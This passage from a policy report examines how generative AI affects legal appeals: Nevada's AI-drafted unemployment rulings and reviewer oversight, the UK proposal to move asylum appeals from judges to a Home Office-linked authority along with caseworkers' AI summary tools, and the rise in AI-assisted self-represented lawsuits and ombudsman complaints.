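### How many wrong rulings would remain

Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 rulings and 90 percent are correct. If reviewers correct 60 of the 100 wrong ones, the other 40 go out, or 4 percent of the total.

Whether 40 is a bad result depends on how many mistakes referees make when they write all 1,000 rulings themselves:

| Referees' own error rate | Wrong rulings without AI | Wrong rulings with AI and review | Effect of the tool |
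|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 40 | Twice as many errors |
| 4% | 40 | 40 | No change |
| 8% | 80 | 40 | Half as many errors |

DETR has not published an error rate for its referees, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. Amy Perez, who worked on modernizing unemployment systems for Colorado and the US Department of Labor, said agencies should use such tools only if they are "as good as or better than a human". Nevada's contract does not require this comparison, so a tool could meet the 90 percent requirement and still make the final rulings worse.

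The agency could estimate how many of its past rulings were wrong by having several referees each decide the same set of old appeals, without seeing the original decision or an AI draft. If three experienced referees agreed on an outcome and the original ruling went the other way, the original was probably wrong. Counting the rulings that higher bodies overturn would be a poor substitute, because many people who lose never appeal further.

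Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. If they wrongly changed 10 of the 900 correct drafts, the number of wrong rulings would rise from 40 to 50. A more accurate tool may not lead to fewer wrong rulings, either. At 95 percent accuracy, only 50 drafts would be wrong, but if reviewers came to trust the tool and caught only 10 of them, 40 wrong rulings would still go out. State senator Skip Daly expressed this worry when he said, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

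### Whether referees would notice a wrong draft

DETR has published figures on speed and a target for accuracy, but no figures on how often its reviewers catch a wrong draft. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and the security documents. He thought Google's platform was secure but warned that reviewers might trust the AI's decisions too much.

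Driscoll was more certain that they would. He called this tendency, known as automation bias, one of the best-documented findings in research on how people use machines, but cited no study. He also pointed to lawsuits over health insurers' use of algorithms, in which doctors allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. Those doctors are a poor comparison with Nevada's referees, who, as Stanfield told Route Fifty, "participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for".

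The strongest argument for Nevada's design is that the referee who heard the case also checks the draft. For example, a referee who questioned a housekeeper may remember a text message that the draft leaves out. A colleague who did not attend the hearing would have only the transcript and exhibits, and nobody can read the transcript of a five-hour hearing in 30 minutes. The referee's memory will be less reliable if she checks the draft three weeks and 40 hearings later, so the agency should have her check it on the day of the hearing.

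Experiments give mixed evidence on human review. In Li and colleagues' study of Chinese consumer disputes, advice said to come from AI strengthened the bias toward merchants who cited the platform's rules. In a Nevada appeal, a hotel that quotes its attendance policy might benefit in the same way, though trained referees may be harder to sway. By contrast, the preliminary tests on debt claims in Los Angeles found fewer errors with AI.

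The software in Los Angeles helped people examine documents, while participants in the Chinese study received a recommended outcome. Nevada's tool does both. DETR could keep most of the benefit by first giving the referee a list of the exhibits, the conflicts in the testimony and the relevant law. The referee would record a provisional decision and only then see the AI's draft. This would take her a few minutes, since she has already heard the case, and any disagreement between her decision and the draft would show her where to look more closely.

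The agency could also test how well its referees review AI drafts. It could take 200 old appeals with well-established outcomes and prepare correct drafts for 180 and drafts containing a serious mistake for the other 20. Some referees would review the drafts under normal time limits, while others would decide the same appeals without AI. The results would show how many of the planted mistakes the reviewing referees caught, how many correct drafts they introduced mistakes into, and whether they decided the appeals more accurately than the referees working without AI. Repeating the test after a year would show whether they had become complacent.

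DETR instead plans to rely on a committee that would meet weekly while staff adjust the tool and every three months once it is in use. A fault that appeared just after a meeting could affect three months of rulings before the committee discussed it.

### Eleven days to appeal again

If the referee signs a wrong ruling, the housekeeper has another 11 days to appeal to the agency's Board of Review. The board must hear the case if the referee changed the agency's original decision, but it can decline if the referee confirmed it.

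The housekeeper is therefore in the weaker position. The agency refused her benefits and the draft ruling upheld the refusal, so she needs the board's permission to appeal further. If the referee had ruled for her, the hotel could have appealed without permission, provided it was a party to the case. The rule saves the board from rehearing cases that two officials have already decided the same way. It makes less sense if the second official mainly approved a draft that repeated the agency's mistake.

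If the board takes the case, it can consider new evidence and reach its own view of the facts. It can also review a ruling without an appeal, but only within 11 days. If the board regularly examined a random sample of AI-drafted rulings, it would find some mistakes that claimants had missed.

A claimant can appeal the board's decision to a state district court, again within a short deadline. The Nevada Legislature limits the court to questions of law, and the board's findings of fact are conclusive if evidence supports them and there is no fraud. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, warned that a court might therefore be unable to overturn a ruling based on a fact the AI had invented.

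That seems too pessimistic when the AI has made up a fact, because no evidence in the record would support it. Her warning applies better to disputed facts. If the hotel's manager testified that the housekeeper quit, that testimony is some evidence for the finding, and a judge will normally let it stand even if the draft ignored the housekeeper's text message. The housekeeper would also have trouble proving that the software caused the mistake, as a party would with an arbitral award drafted by AI.

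People who discover a fault late may also find that the hearing record is gone, because the agency may destroy it six months after the decision if nobody has sought further review. A claimant can then ask a district court for an unusual remedy, an entirely new trial, but she must show a good reason for not having appealed earlier. Learning a year later that the tool had skipped some of the exhibits might count as a good reason, though a judge would have to decide.

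Nevada's project does not move any disputes out of court. State law gave these appeals to officials inside the agency long before generative AI existed. In 2019, the housekeeper would have had the same hearing and the same limited access to a judge. Unlike Michigan's MiDAS, the tool does not create new disputes either. But because Nevada's courts rarely look at the facts again, a mistake in the draft that the referee and the board both miss will usually be permanent.

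## Replacing asylum judges in the United Kingdom

The British government wants to move asylum appeals from judges to a new authority, where most adjudicators would not need legal training. Few proposals fit the definition of dejudicialization as closely. Nevada's tool, by contrast, leaves unemployment appeals with the officials who already hear them. AI did not prompt the British plan, but officials now use generative AI when they first decide an asylum claim, and a refusal can lead to an appeal.

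Suppose a woman tells the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, that police in her country detained her twice because of her politics. A caseworker interviews her, finds her dates inconsistent and refuses her asylum claim. At present, she can appeal to the immigration and asylum chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears her evidence and decides whether to believe her. The Immigration and Asylum Bill would send her appeal to the Independent Immigration Appeals Authority instead.

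### What the Bill would change

Under the UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, the authority would decide asylum and human rights appeals, some bail applications, and appeals by people the government has stripped of citizenship. The Home Secretary, who heads the Home Office, would appoint the authority's chair, its professional standards officer, its first chief executive and its first chief appeals officer. The chair would appoint later chief executives and chief appeals officers, and the chief executive would appoint the adjudicators.

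| | First-tier Tribunal | Proposed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Top official | The Senior President of Tribunals appoints the chamber's president | The Home Secretary appoints the chair |
| Choice of decision-makers | The independent Judicial Appointments Commission selects judges | The chief executive appoints adjudicators |
| Legal experience | At least five years | Two years or comparable experience for senior adjudicators, none for executive adjudicators |
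| Procedure rules | An independent committee writes them | The authority makes them, with a board that the chair appoints |
| Funding | Ministry of Justice | Home Office, which may attach conditions |
| Further challenge | Appeal on a point of law, with permission | Appeal on a point of law, with permission, but no judicial review |

The government introduced the Bill on June 30, 2026, according to the Home Office's factsheets, *Immigration and Asylum Bill 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Commons Passes Bill Extending Standard Migrant Settlement Wait to 10 Years* (2026) reports that the House of Commons passed it by 290 votes to 94 on November 17. The House of Lords' *Order Paper for 6 January 2027* lists the Bill's second reading, the first full debate in the upper house. As of December 2026, the Bill is not law, and judges still hear the appeals. The government wants the authority to begin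 work in late 2027, according to the Law Gazette.

Members of Parliament sought opposing changes to the Bill. The UK Parliament's *Committee Stage* (2026), a list of proposed amendments, includes one from Siân Berry to restore judicial review and one from Chris Philp to abolish the appeal to the Upper Tribunal, the court-like body above the First-tier Tribunal. The version that reached the Lords keeps the appeal and still excludes judicial review.

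### The government's case

The tribunal has a serious backlog. It had 139,000 open cases at the end of December 2025, according to the Home Office's call for evidence, *The new Independent Appeals Body* (2026). Appeals that finished in the last three months of that year had taken 58 weeks on average, nine weeks longer than a year earlier. By March 2026, the caseload had reached 151,767 and the average had risen to 61 weeks, according to a minister's statement in Westminster Brief's *Immigration and Asylum*.

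These averages cover every kind of appeal. *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (interim report)*, from the IMA, gives a mean of 67 weeks for asylum cases and 71 weeks for human rights cases in early 2026. The IMA is a public body that monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK. The woman in the example could wait well over a year to learn whether she may stay, even if she is entitled to protection throughout.

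Ministers say that more sitting days and more judges cannot clear the backlog. A new immigration judge needs at least five years of experience after qualifying as a lawyer, so the tribunal competes with other courts for a small pool of candidates. The authority could recruit more widely, and the Home Office suggests former police officers, social workers, civil servants, planning inspectors and local councillors. It would train them before they decided any appeals, and it is considering how to give them legal advice and experienced mentors.

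The government's plan also has some precedent. Immigration adjudicators came from a range of professions until 1999, and between 2005 and 2010 the Lord Chancellor could appoint members without legal qualifications to the tribunal then in place. Neither the Refugee Convention nor the European Convention on Human Rights requires a legally qualified judge for these appeals. But the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the Law Gazette that governments abandoned the earlier systems because they were not fit for purpose. Past use alone doesn't show whether those systems worked well, and the Home Office does not present figures on how accurately the earlier adjudicators decided cases.

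Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, compares the new adjudicators with magistrates, parole board members, ombudsmen and planning inspectors. "You don't have to be a judge to have good judgement," she argued. The comparison with magistrates is fair when it comes to deciding whom to believe, which lay people do in criminal courts every day. However, magistrates usually sit in small panels with a legal adviser beside them. An adjudicator who sat alone and could only consult a lawyer by telephone would have much less help, so the comparison depends on arrangements the Home Office was still working out when it asked for evidence.

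### Independence from the Home Office

The Home Office is a party to all these appeals, so its power over the authority is a more serious concern than British Columbia's similar power over its online tribunal. The province has no stake in most small claims.

Joanna Bell, who teaches law at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)* that this new relationship with the Home Office, rather than the use of lay adjudicators, is the heart of the Bill. A Home Secretary could influence the authority through her appointees, who would choose the adjudicators, shape the procedure rules and set the tone of the organization. The authority would also have a legal duty to consider the public interest, including its own role as "a key part of the immigration and asylum system". Nobody has defined what the public interest requires of that system, so Bell expects the authority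 to look to the Home Secretary of the day for the answer.

The third route is through funding, to which the Home Office could attach conditions. Bell worries that these would include targets. A Home Secretary might make part of the budget depend on the authority's deciding 100,000 appeals a year. An adjudicator with five files to finish by Friday would then have less time to read the medical report of the woman who says that police detained her, even though nobody had told him to disbelieve her. If she has the burden of convincing him, a hurried reading probably hurts her more than it hurts the Home Office.

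The Bill offers some protection by requiring the authority to "aim to be accessible, fair and independent" and barring ministers from seeking to influence particular decisions through special access to adjudicators. That rule would stop a minister from calling an adjudicator about one case, but it does not clearly rule out a target that affects all cases. An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Report Stage* (2026) lets an ombudsman investigate complaints about the authority's administration, such as lost papers, but not an adjudicator's decisions.

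The Home Secretary would also have the power to set default time limits for appeals and to ask the authority to hurry individual cases, according to the *Immigration and Asylum Bill parliamentary briefing* (2026) by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity fears that rushed mistakes could send people back to serious harm. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, says in its *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026) that the Home Office would control the authority to a significant extent.

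The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA), whose members mostly represent migrants, calls these plans incompatible with judicial independence. ILPA's *Immigration and Asylum Bill 2026* (2026) quotes the government's aim of a body "integrated into the immigration system to ensure cases flow through quickly to removal". The full passage limits this to unsuccessful appeals, but it is still an odd way to describe a body that should be equally ready to rule against the government. ILPA wants the Ministry of Justice and the Judicial Appointments Commission to oversee recruitment, which would address the problem of appointments and still allow lay adjudicators.

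### Adjudicators without legal training

Bell accepts that people who aren't lawyers can have good judgment. Her main concern is whether the government can recruit and train enough people to do an asylum adjudicator's job by late 2027. Adjudicators have to apply several layers of law that change often, and must raise obvious human rights points even if the person appealing has missed them. Many of the people appealing are vulnerable, and some have no lawyer.

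The last requirement is especially important for the woman in the example. She may mention, without knowing that it matters, that her brother disappeared after the police came looking for her. A judge with experience of these cases would probably recognize that this supports her claim and ask about it. A former planning inspector might be just as patient and fair but not recognize its importance.

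The Public Law Project's *Call for Evidence* (2026), a response to questions from the Home Office, reports that one in five people have no representation at their hearings. It also cites a 2023 inspection in which fewer than half of the caseworkers who answered a survey felt that the Home Office's training had prepared them for the job. That is a poor record, though dissatisfied caseworkers may have been more likely to reply. The Home Office has also said that someone independent would design the adjudicators' training.

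Bell suggests widening the pool of decision-makers more simply, by letting people without legal qualifications join the existing tribunal. Its judges could then train them and take the harder cases. The government's argument about capacity supports this option just as well as it supports a new authority. It does not justify having the Home Office, rather than the Ministry of Justice, pay for the hearings or having the Home Secretary appoint the chair.

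A separate body also takes time to build. According to the Public Law Project, the government has conceded that the tribunal and the authority will operate in parallel "for some considerable time", and the government's impact assessment does not include a figure for the costs of the transition. One member of the Lords estimated that the tribunal would still be hearing appeals in the 2040s. That seems extreme, but even a few years of parallel operation would mean paying for two sets of managers, rules and training programs while the backlog is at its worst. A lower entry requirement may not make recruitment much easier, because the work would still be difficult, policy would still change constantly, and the press and politicians would still attack the people who do it.

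Parliament has already tried another way to speed up the tribunal. Since August 12, 2026, judges have generally had to decide appeals by people in asylum accommodation and some foreign offenders within 24 weeks, according to *The new 24-week timeframe for certain immigration and asylum appeals* (2026), a notice from GMIAU, a Manchester legal charity. The average appeal takes 61 weeks, so the tribunal will have trouble meeting the target without making everyone else wait longer. The target had been in force for only three months when the Commons voted to replace the tribunal, which was too soon to know what it would achieve.

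### Hearings on paper or by video

In its call for evidence, the Home Office asked whether the authority should assume that it will decide most cases from documents or in remote hearings, and hold hearings in person only where fairness requires them. This was not settled policy. The Bill leaves procedure to rules that the authority would make later, so Parliament may approve the new body without knowing how it would hear most people's cases.

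Written decisions work well when the documents contain the answer. British Columbia's tribunal decides most small claims this way, and a lease, for example, shows whether it covers April to June. Many asylum appeals, however, depend on whether a person is telling the truth. If an appellant gave one date for her arrest at the interview and a different one in her statement, she may have lied, the interpreter may have misheard, or she may have mixed up two arrests. A judge at a hearing can ask her to explain the difference, which someone who reads only the papers cannot do.

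The Public Law Project notes that the tribunal's current rules contain a presumption against deciding an appeal on paper without the parties' consent. Its objection to video is more qualified. Its researchers interviewed refugees and asylum seekers about remote legal advice, and many found it harder to describe past trauma, trust the other person or follow an interpreter over a bad connection. Some thought they were less likely to be listened to. But remote services helped people who were too ill to travel.

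This research covered meetings with lawyers, not hearings, and relied on people's accounts of their experience rather than on case results, so it cannot show that video hearings make people lose. It does support letting people choose between video and attending in person. Someone who lives 200 miles from the hearing center may sensibly prefer video, while someone else may need to be in the room, and the authority would find it difficult to tell from a file who needs which option.

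### Why the first hearing matters so much

The Home Office stresses that people could still ask to appeal to the Upper Tribunal on points of law. The authority could also review its own decision once. After that, ILPA explains, a person would need permission to appeal further and could not seek judicial review instead.

The change in who hears the woman's evidence would probably affect her more than the loss of judicial review. The Upper Tribunal already hears appeals only on points of law, so it would usually leave alone a finding that she invented the second arrest. Her best chance of correcting a factual mistake is the first appeal, which the Bill takes away from judges.

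Legal mistakes could still be corrected, but correcting them could add to the Upper Tribunal's caseload. If the authority decided 60,000 appeals a year and its rate of legal error were 5 percentage points higher than the tribunal's, it would make 3,000 more flawed decisions. If everyone affected appealed, the Upper Tribunal, which still has to use judges, would receive 3,000 extra cases. Bell and JUSTICE both expect something like this. Their prediction depends on adjudicators making more mistakes than judges, which is likely at first but not certain in the long run if the training is good and senior adjudicators take the complicated cases. Settlement, which England's Digital Justice System relies on for civil disputes, could not relieve this pressure.

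### How often the Home Office gets it wrong

From July to September 2025, judges allowed 39 percent of the asylum appeals they decided. ILPA cites a success rate of 36 percent, or as much as 66 percent if cases that the Home Office reconsidered are included. Over a third of the cases that closed that quarter were withdrawn, many of them because the Home Office could not defend its decision.

The 66 percent figure is the most anyone could reasonably claim. The Home Office may reconsider a refusal, or a judge may allow an appeal, because new evidence has arrived or conditions have changed in the person's country, so the caseworker might have decided correctly based on the file at the time. People with weak claims may also be less likely to appeal, although wanting to stay in the country gives them a reason to try.

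The Public Law Project reports that the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found significant errors, or errors serious enough to fail the quality check, in 42 percent of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025. This figure comes from the decisions themselves, so it does not depend on who chooses to appeal. But an error in a decision letter does not always change the outcome, so the share of people wrongly refused may be lower. The two sets of figures measure different things, but both suggest that first decisions are often unreliable.

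That makes the quality of the appeal more important. If the 39 percent rate held and adjudicators wrongly dismissed one in ten of the appeals that a judge would have allowed, 390 of every 10,000 people who appealed would lose a case they should have won. Some of them would face removal to a country where they were in danger.

It also weakens the government's explanation for the delays. Mahmood has accused people of "gaming the system" with vexatious appeals. Some surely do, and a wait of more than a year gives a person with a hopeless claim a good reason to appeal. But an appeal that succeeds was not vexatious, and the Ministry of Justice had no reliable data on repeated appeals when the audit office reported in December 2025. ILPA instead blames poor first decisions and a shortage of legal aid lawyers. Better first decisions would reduce the number of appeals, whoever hears them, because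 people granted asylum at the start don't need to appeal.

### Two AI tools for caseworkers

The Home Office has introduced two generative AI tools for the first decision on an asylum claim. One summarizes asylum interviews, and the other searches the department's policy information about the countries people come from. Both use language models to prepare material for a caseworker, who still decides the claim. They are much closer to the document tool in Los Angeles than to the tool in Nevada, which recommends an outcome.

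The Home Office piloted two AI tools in 2024, one that summarises asylum interviews and one that searches policy. It published the results the next year as *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*. On average, the summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case and the policy search saved 37. The Home Office removed 9 percent of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked proper references to the interview. It has since rolled out both tools.

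Saving an hour per case is useful. An asylum interview can produce a long transcript, and a caseworker searching country guidance by hand may miss a relevant page. If she spends the saved hour checking the evidence, the decision may improve.

The 9 percent figure is harder to interpret. In a pilot, removing a bad summary is a sign that the checks worked. But the removal rate does not show how many bad summaries remained or whether caseworkers noticed them, which is what matters for applicants. As in Nevada, thorough checking would also use up much of the 23 minutes saved, because caseworkers save that time by reading less of the transcript.

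Small mistakes in a summary can do a lot of damage because caseworkers often judge truthfulness by comparing details. Suppose the woman said that the police arrested her in March and again in May, and the summary merges the two arrests into one. When her written statement mentions both, she appears to have added one to strengthen her claim. The caseworker then refuses her because of an inconsistency that the software created. A caseworker who did not conduct the interview can't catch the error from memory, as a Nevada referee who heard the witness might.

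Errors in the country search could be harder to spot. If it returns guidance on how the police treat party leaders but misses a paragraph on ordinary members, the refusal letter will cite a real document accurately, but its conclusion will still be wrong. A lawyer who knows the country might find the missing paragraph, but an asylum seeker without a lawyer almost certainly would not.

The Home Office does not tell applicants when it has used AI tools on their claims. An applicant who knew that software had summarized her interview could ask her lawyer to compare the summary with the transcript. Otherwise, she may assume that the caseworker read everything and did not believe her. The department can fairly respond that officials have always used notes and search engines without announcing it, and that the caseworker is responsible for the decision. On appeal, an applicant can still correct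 an error in the summary if the judge or adjudicator goes back to the transcript, so safeguards at that stage matter more as the department relies more on AI in initial decisions.

Sending a short notice and a copy of the summary with the refusal letter would cost very little. It might lead to more challenges, some over trivial errors, but it would also give the department free corrections from applicants, who are best able to spot mistakes in the summary.

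### Did AI create the backlog?

AI cannot have been the original cause, because the pilots did not begin until 2024. Asylum decisions had already increased fourfold in 2023, and the audit office found that this moved the pressure from first decisions to appeals, where there were too few lawyers and judges. According to figures that the IMA quotes, unresolved appeals rose from 7,000 in early 2023 to 51,000 in March 2025. The number clearly grew, although this count evidently covers fewer kinds of appeal than the 151,767, so the two do not form a single trend.

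Government policy explains much of what followed. While it planned to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, the Home Office stopped deciding the claims of people who had arrived illegally since March 7, 2023. It resumed in July 2024 with another backlog to clear. It then granted a smaller share of claims, and refusals rose by 79 percent in 2025, to 62,000 applications. A surge of grants would have given the tribunal little work, so its workload depends more on how many claims the Home Office refuses than on how fast it decides them.

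AI could add to the tribunal's backlog now, though probably not by much on its own. If a caseworker spends 12 hours on each claim and AI tools save her one hour, she can decide about 9 percent more claims in the same time. A 9 percent increase in the 62,000 annual refusals would be about 5,600 more, and if 60 percent of those people appealed, the tribunal would receive about 3,400 extra appeals a year. By comparison, its caseload grew by nearly 13,000 in the first three months of 2026.

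Most of these extra appeals would have been made later anyway. A faster caseworker moves the woman from the queue for a decision to the queue for a judge. Once the Home Office clears its backlog, it can decide claims only as fast as people make them, so the extra appeals stop. A lasting increase would require another change, for example if caseworkers trusted bad summaries and wrongly refused more people, or if the department used the time saved to cut staff instead of improving decisions. If the tools led to better decisions, the number of appeals could fall.

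Early appeals can still do harm by moving the queue to the tribunal, which makes the tribunal appear to be failing even if its judges work as fast as before. The 2023 surge had this effect without AI. Ministers now cite the resulting delays as the reason to replace the tribunal. A department that speeds up its own decisions can therefore strengthen its case for taking appeals away from judges, even if no one intends this.

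The Home Office and the Ministry of Justice could avoid this by planning for both stages together. Before expanding an AI tool, the Home Office could estimate how many more refusals it would produce each month and agree with the Ministry of Justice on how many more hearings that would require. It could also publish appeal success rates separately for claims decided with and without the tools. If judges overturned AI-assisted refusals more often, the department would know that the hour it saved on a decision was adding a day of hearings for others. Caseworkers may use the tools on longer or more complicated interviews, but the department has the records to adjust the comparison for that.

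### Judges can use AI too

Tribunal judges have access to the same kind of technology. The judiciary's 2025 guidance on AI, which covers courts and tribunals, says judges can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work devices. It describes summarizing text as potentially useful but advises against using AI for legal research or analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own names.

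The government could also increase capacity by giving judges AI tools. Suppose an immigration judge spends a day preparing and hearing an appeal and another day writing the decision. If AI cut the writing to half a day by organizing the evidence and producing a chronology, the judge could decide a third more appeals. No pilot in the tribunal has shown a saving of that size, and the judge would have to check the chronology. But a much smaller gain would still help, and it wouldn't require a new authority, a second set of rules or years of running two systems in parallel.

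The new authority could also use AI, and might be more inclined to. Its executive adjudicators would need more help with the law than judges do and would be less able to recognize a wrong answer. A newly trained adjudicator may accept a summary that misstates the legal test, particularly if it is well written and the deadline for a target is approaching, whereas a judge who has decided 500 asylum appeals will often notice the error.

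Using AI at both stages also creates a risk for the tribunal. If the caseworker relied on a summary that merged the woman's two arrests, and the judge's software then summarized the refusal letter along with the rest of the file, the same mistake could appear in both the letter and the new summary. The judge might then take the summary as confirmation of the letter. The woman needs at least one person to read what she said at her interview, and a tribunal that adopts AI to save time should keep the hour its judges spend on the transcript.

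## People using AI to bring and contest claims

People who want to sue an employer, answer a debt claim or appeal a refusal can use AI too. A free chatbot can turn a few paragraphs of complaint into a document that resembles a lawyer's work. If this brings more people to court, AI counteracts the movement of disputes out of the courts, at least until the extra cases give officials a reason to send some elsewhere.

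### How a chatbot changes the decision to sue

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model how a person with a legal problem decides whether to hire a lawyer, represent herself or give up. Each of the first two options is worth her chance of winning multiplied by the value of the claim, minus what the option costs her. In their model, AI lowers only the cost of drafting.

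Suppose a lawyer charges $3,000 per case and wins half the time. Someone who represents herself wins a fifth of the time and puts in work she values at $1,500. People with claims above $6,000 will hire the lawyer, and everyone else will give up. If a chatbot reduces the work to $750, representing oneself becomes the best option for claims between $3,750 and $7,500. In this group, people with claims below $6,000 would otherwise have given up, and the rest would have hired a lawyer.

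The model holds the chance of winning fixed, but a chatbot could raise it by pointing out a good argument, or lead someone to believe that a hopeless claim is strong. A defendant also faces a different choice, because an answer drafted with a chatbot could prevent a default judgment. Nearly all Robodebt recipients left their appeal rights unused, and similar help might have led more of them to appeal.

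### More plaintiffs in American federal courts

For nearly two decades, about 11 percent of non-prisoner federal civil cases involved a self-represented party. The share reached 16.8 percent in the year to September 2025. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that plaintiffs account for nearly all of the increase. Cases in which only the plaintiff was self-represented rose from an average of 19,705 a year before 2023 to 39,167, while those in which only the defendant was self-represented fell slightly. Federal courts hear few ordinary debt suits, so these figures are weak evidence of whether chatbots help debtors respond.

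Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 per year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023, 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and probably too few from self-represented people, so it can't show how many of the new plaintiffs used a chatbot. Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the increase.

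Zhang and colleagues came closer to a causal test by using prisoners, who generally have little access to chatbots, as a comparison group. A backlog or a change in a court's filing rules should affect both groups. By 2025, the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' share, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. However, about nine in ten prisoner cases already involved a self-represented party, so the prisoners' share had little room to rise. It fell slightly, which accounts for part of the 6.6 points.

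The differences between types of case are more persuasive:

| Type of federal case | Self-represented plaintiffs, 2010–2022 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26% | 38% |
| Other claims under federal statutes | 11% | 21% |
| Real property | 20% | 25% |
| Social Security appeals | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Civil rights plaintiffs usually have to write their own account of what happened, and a chatbot makes that easier. In Social Security appeals, representatives with capped fees already handle most claims. Zhang and colleagues also found no increase in California's small claims, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear. If people had simply become more willing to sue, small claims should have risen too.

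AI is therefore a likely cause of much of the federal increase. Most of that increase came in 2024 and 2025, as more people began using ChatGPT, though other changes in those years could also have contributed. The California result suggests that drafting was never the main obstacle in disputes as small as the $900 electricity bill.

### Better-looking complaints, similar results

One of the new plaintiffs is Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google who speaks English as a second language. He called AI "a game changer" in an interview for Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, and has had some early success in court. But self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

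In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined whether AI improves the chances of people who sue without a lawyer. He scored complaints on three features common in AI writing: even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI uses often. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of complaints that scored high before its release from the share that did afterward. The difference, his estimate of AI use, was 13.9 percent of the later complaints written without a court form.

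The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61 percent of the flagged complaints and 54 percent of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed the flagged ones were no more likely to win. These plaintiffs were more often first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants do not explain the pattern. They were also not clearly poorer, since similar shares of both groups had their court fees waived.

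The dismissal gap may exaggerate the harm. Cohen-Sasson could count only finished cases, and AI use was rising, so the flagged cases were probably newer on average. New cases that have already finished are especially likely to have ended in early dismissal. The score also detects chatbot prose pasted in unchanged, so it may miss people who check and rewrite what the chatbot produces.

To account for unfinished cases, Shah and Levy compared outcomes within six months of filing. Dismissals rose only from about 60 to 63 percent of resolved self-represented cases. Settlements grew from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Even if AI has not improved anyone's odds, more people may now be getting something from a lawsuit, though the data do not include settlement amounts.

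In an October 2026 evaluation that Zhang and colleagues cite, the leading AI model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of complex legal work. Drafting an ordinary complaint is probably easier, but a litigant without a lawyer may not notice errors in the draft.

Citing invented legal authorities is the clearest failure, and courts and tribunals have begun to punish it. 3PB, a group of British barristers, reports that Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission called this an "abuse of process" in an October 2025 case against Ryanair. 3PB advises employers' lawyers to warn claimants that they may have to pay costs if their AI-written correspondence is excessive or their claims are clearly unarguable. Such a warning might stop an abusive claimant, but it might also frighten a worker with a good claim who cited a bad authority into dropping the case.

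### Employment tribunals in Britain

Claims have risen even faster in British employment tribunals. *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports that single claims, which workers bring individually, rose by 39 percent in the year to March 2026, while the tribunals closed 12 percent fewer cases. In the next three months, the tribunals received 14,000 single claims and closed 6,100, leaving 70,000 open, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

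The evidence that AI contributed comes mainly from judges' impressions. Barry Clarke, president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, told tribunal users in October 2025 that unrepresented parties were using AI to draft overly complex claims. The tribunals' *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025) record his view that such use is "usually obvious – at least at the moment". But judges will tend to notice the bad examples, since a short, accurate claim written with a chatbot looks like any other good claim.

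The rise in applications for interim relief is hard to explain without AI. Interim relief lets a tribunal order an employer to take back a dismissed worker or keep paying her wages. Few people without legal training have heard of it, but a chatbot can suggest it to anyone. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the tribunals used to get about 20 applications a year, and that most offices now get about that many each month. With ten regions in England and Wales, that would be roughly 2,400 a year, or 120 times as many. A weak economy could produce more dismissals, but not enough to explain an increase that large.

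The overall rise has other possible causes. Discrimination and whistleblowing claims, which take longer to hear, grew from about 30 percent to 60 percent of claims over 10 to 15 years, and much of that growth probably came before ChatGPT. Workers must normally notify Acas, a public conciliation service, before claiming. Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales* shows its individual cases rose 40 percent between July 2023 and September 2025. Notifying Acas takes little drafting, so easier drafting alone cannot explain that increase, although a chatbot may have encouraged some people to start.

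The Ministry of Justice has also suspended its figures on who has a lawyer in these cases, so outsiders cannot check whether the share of self-represented claimants has risen as it did in the United States.

### Ombudsman schemes

AI can also increase demand on administrative channels such as ombudsmen, who investigate complaints outside court, usually for free. New Zealand's FSCL, an ombudsman for complaints about financial companies, investigated 532 disputes in 2025/26, 49 percent more than the year before. It named consumers' use of AI and difficult economic conditions as causes but did not estimate how much each contributed.

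In *What are people complaining about?*, England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman reported a 33 percent rise in complaints in 2025/26. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales reported a 27 percent rise. These totals do not show whether people used AI to write their complaints, and worse public services could also have caused the increases.

*Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, describes a clear rise in people using generative AI to draft complaints, yet the service's caseload has fallen. In April 2025, it began charging professional representatives, such as claims companies, for the cases they bring, while consumers could still complain for free. The service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports that the share of complaints withdrawn or abandoned then fell from 35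 to 18 percent. The fee apparently mattered more than the effort of drafting a complaint.

The ombudsman sees benefits in AI for people who face a language barrier or struggle to express themselves in writing, but its staff have to check long submissions for false statements. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that the ombudsman considers this an "emerging risk" but "not yet a major operational issue".

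### When an agency automates its refusals

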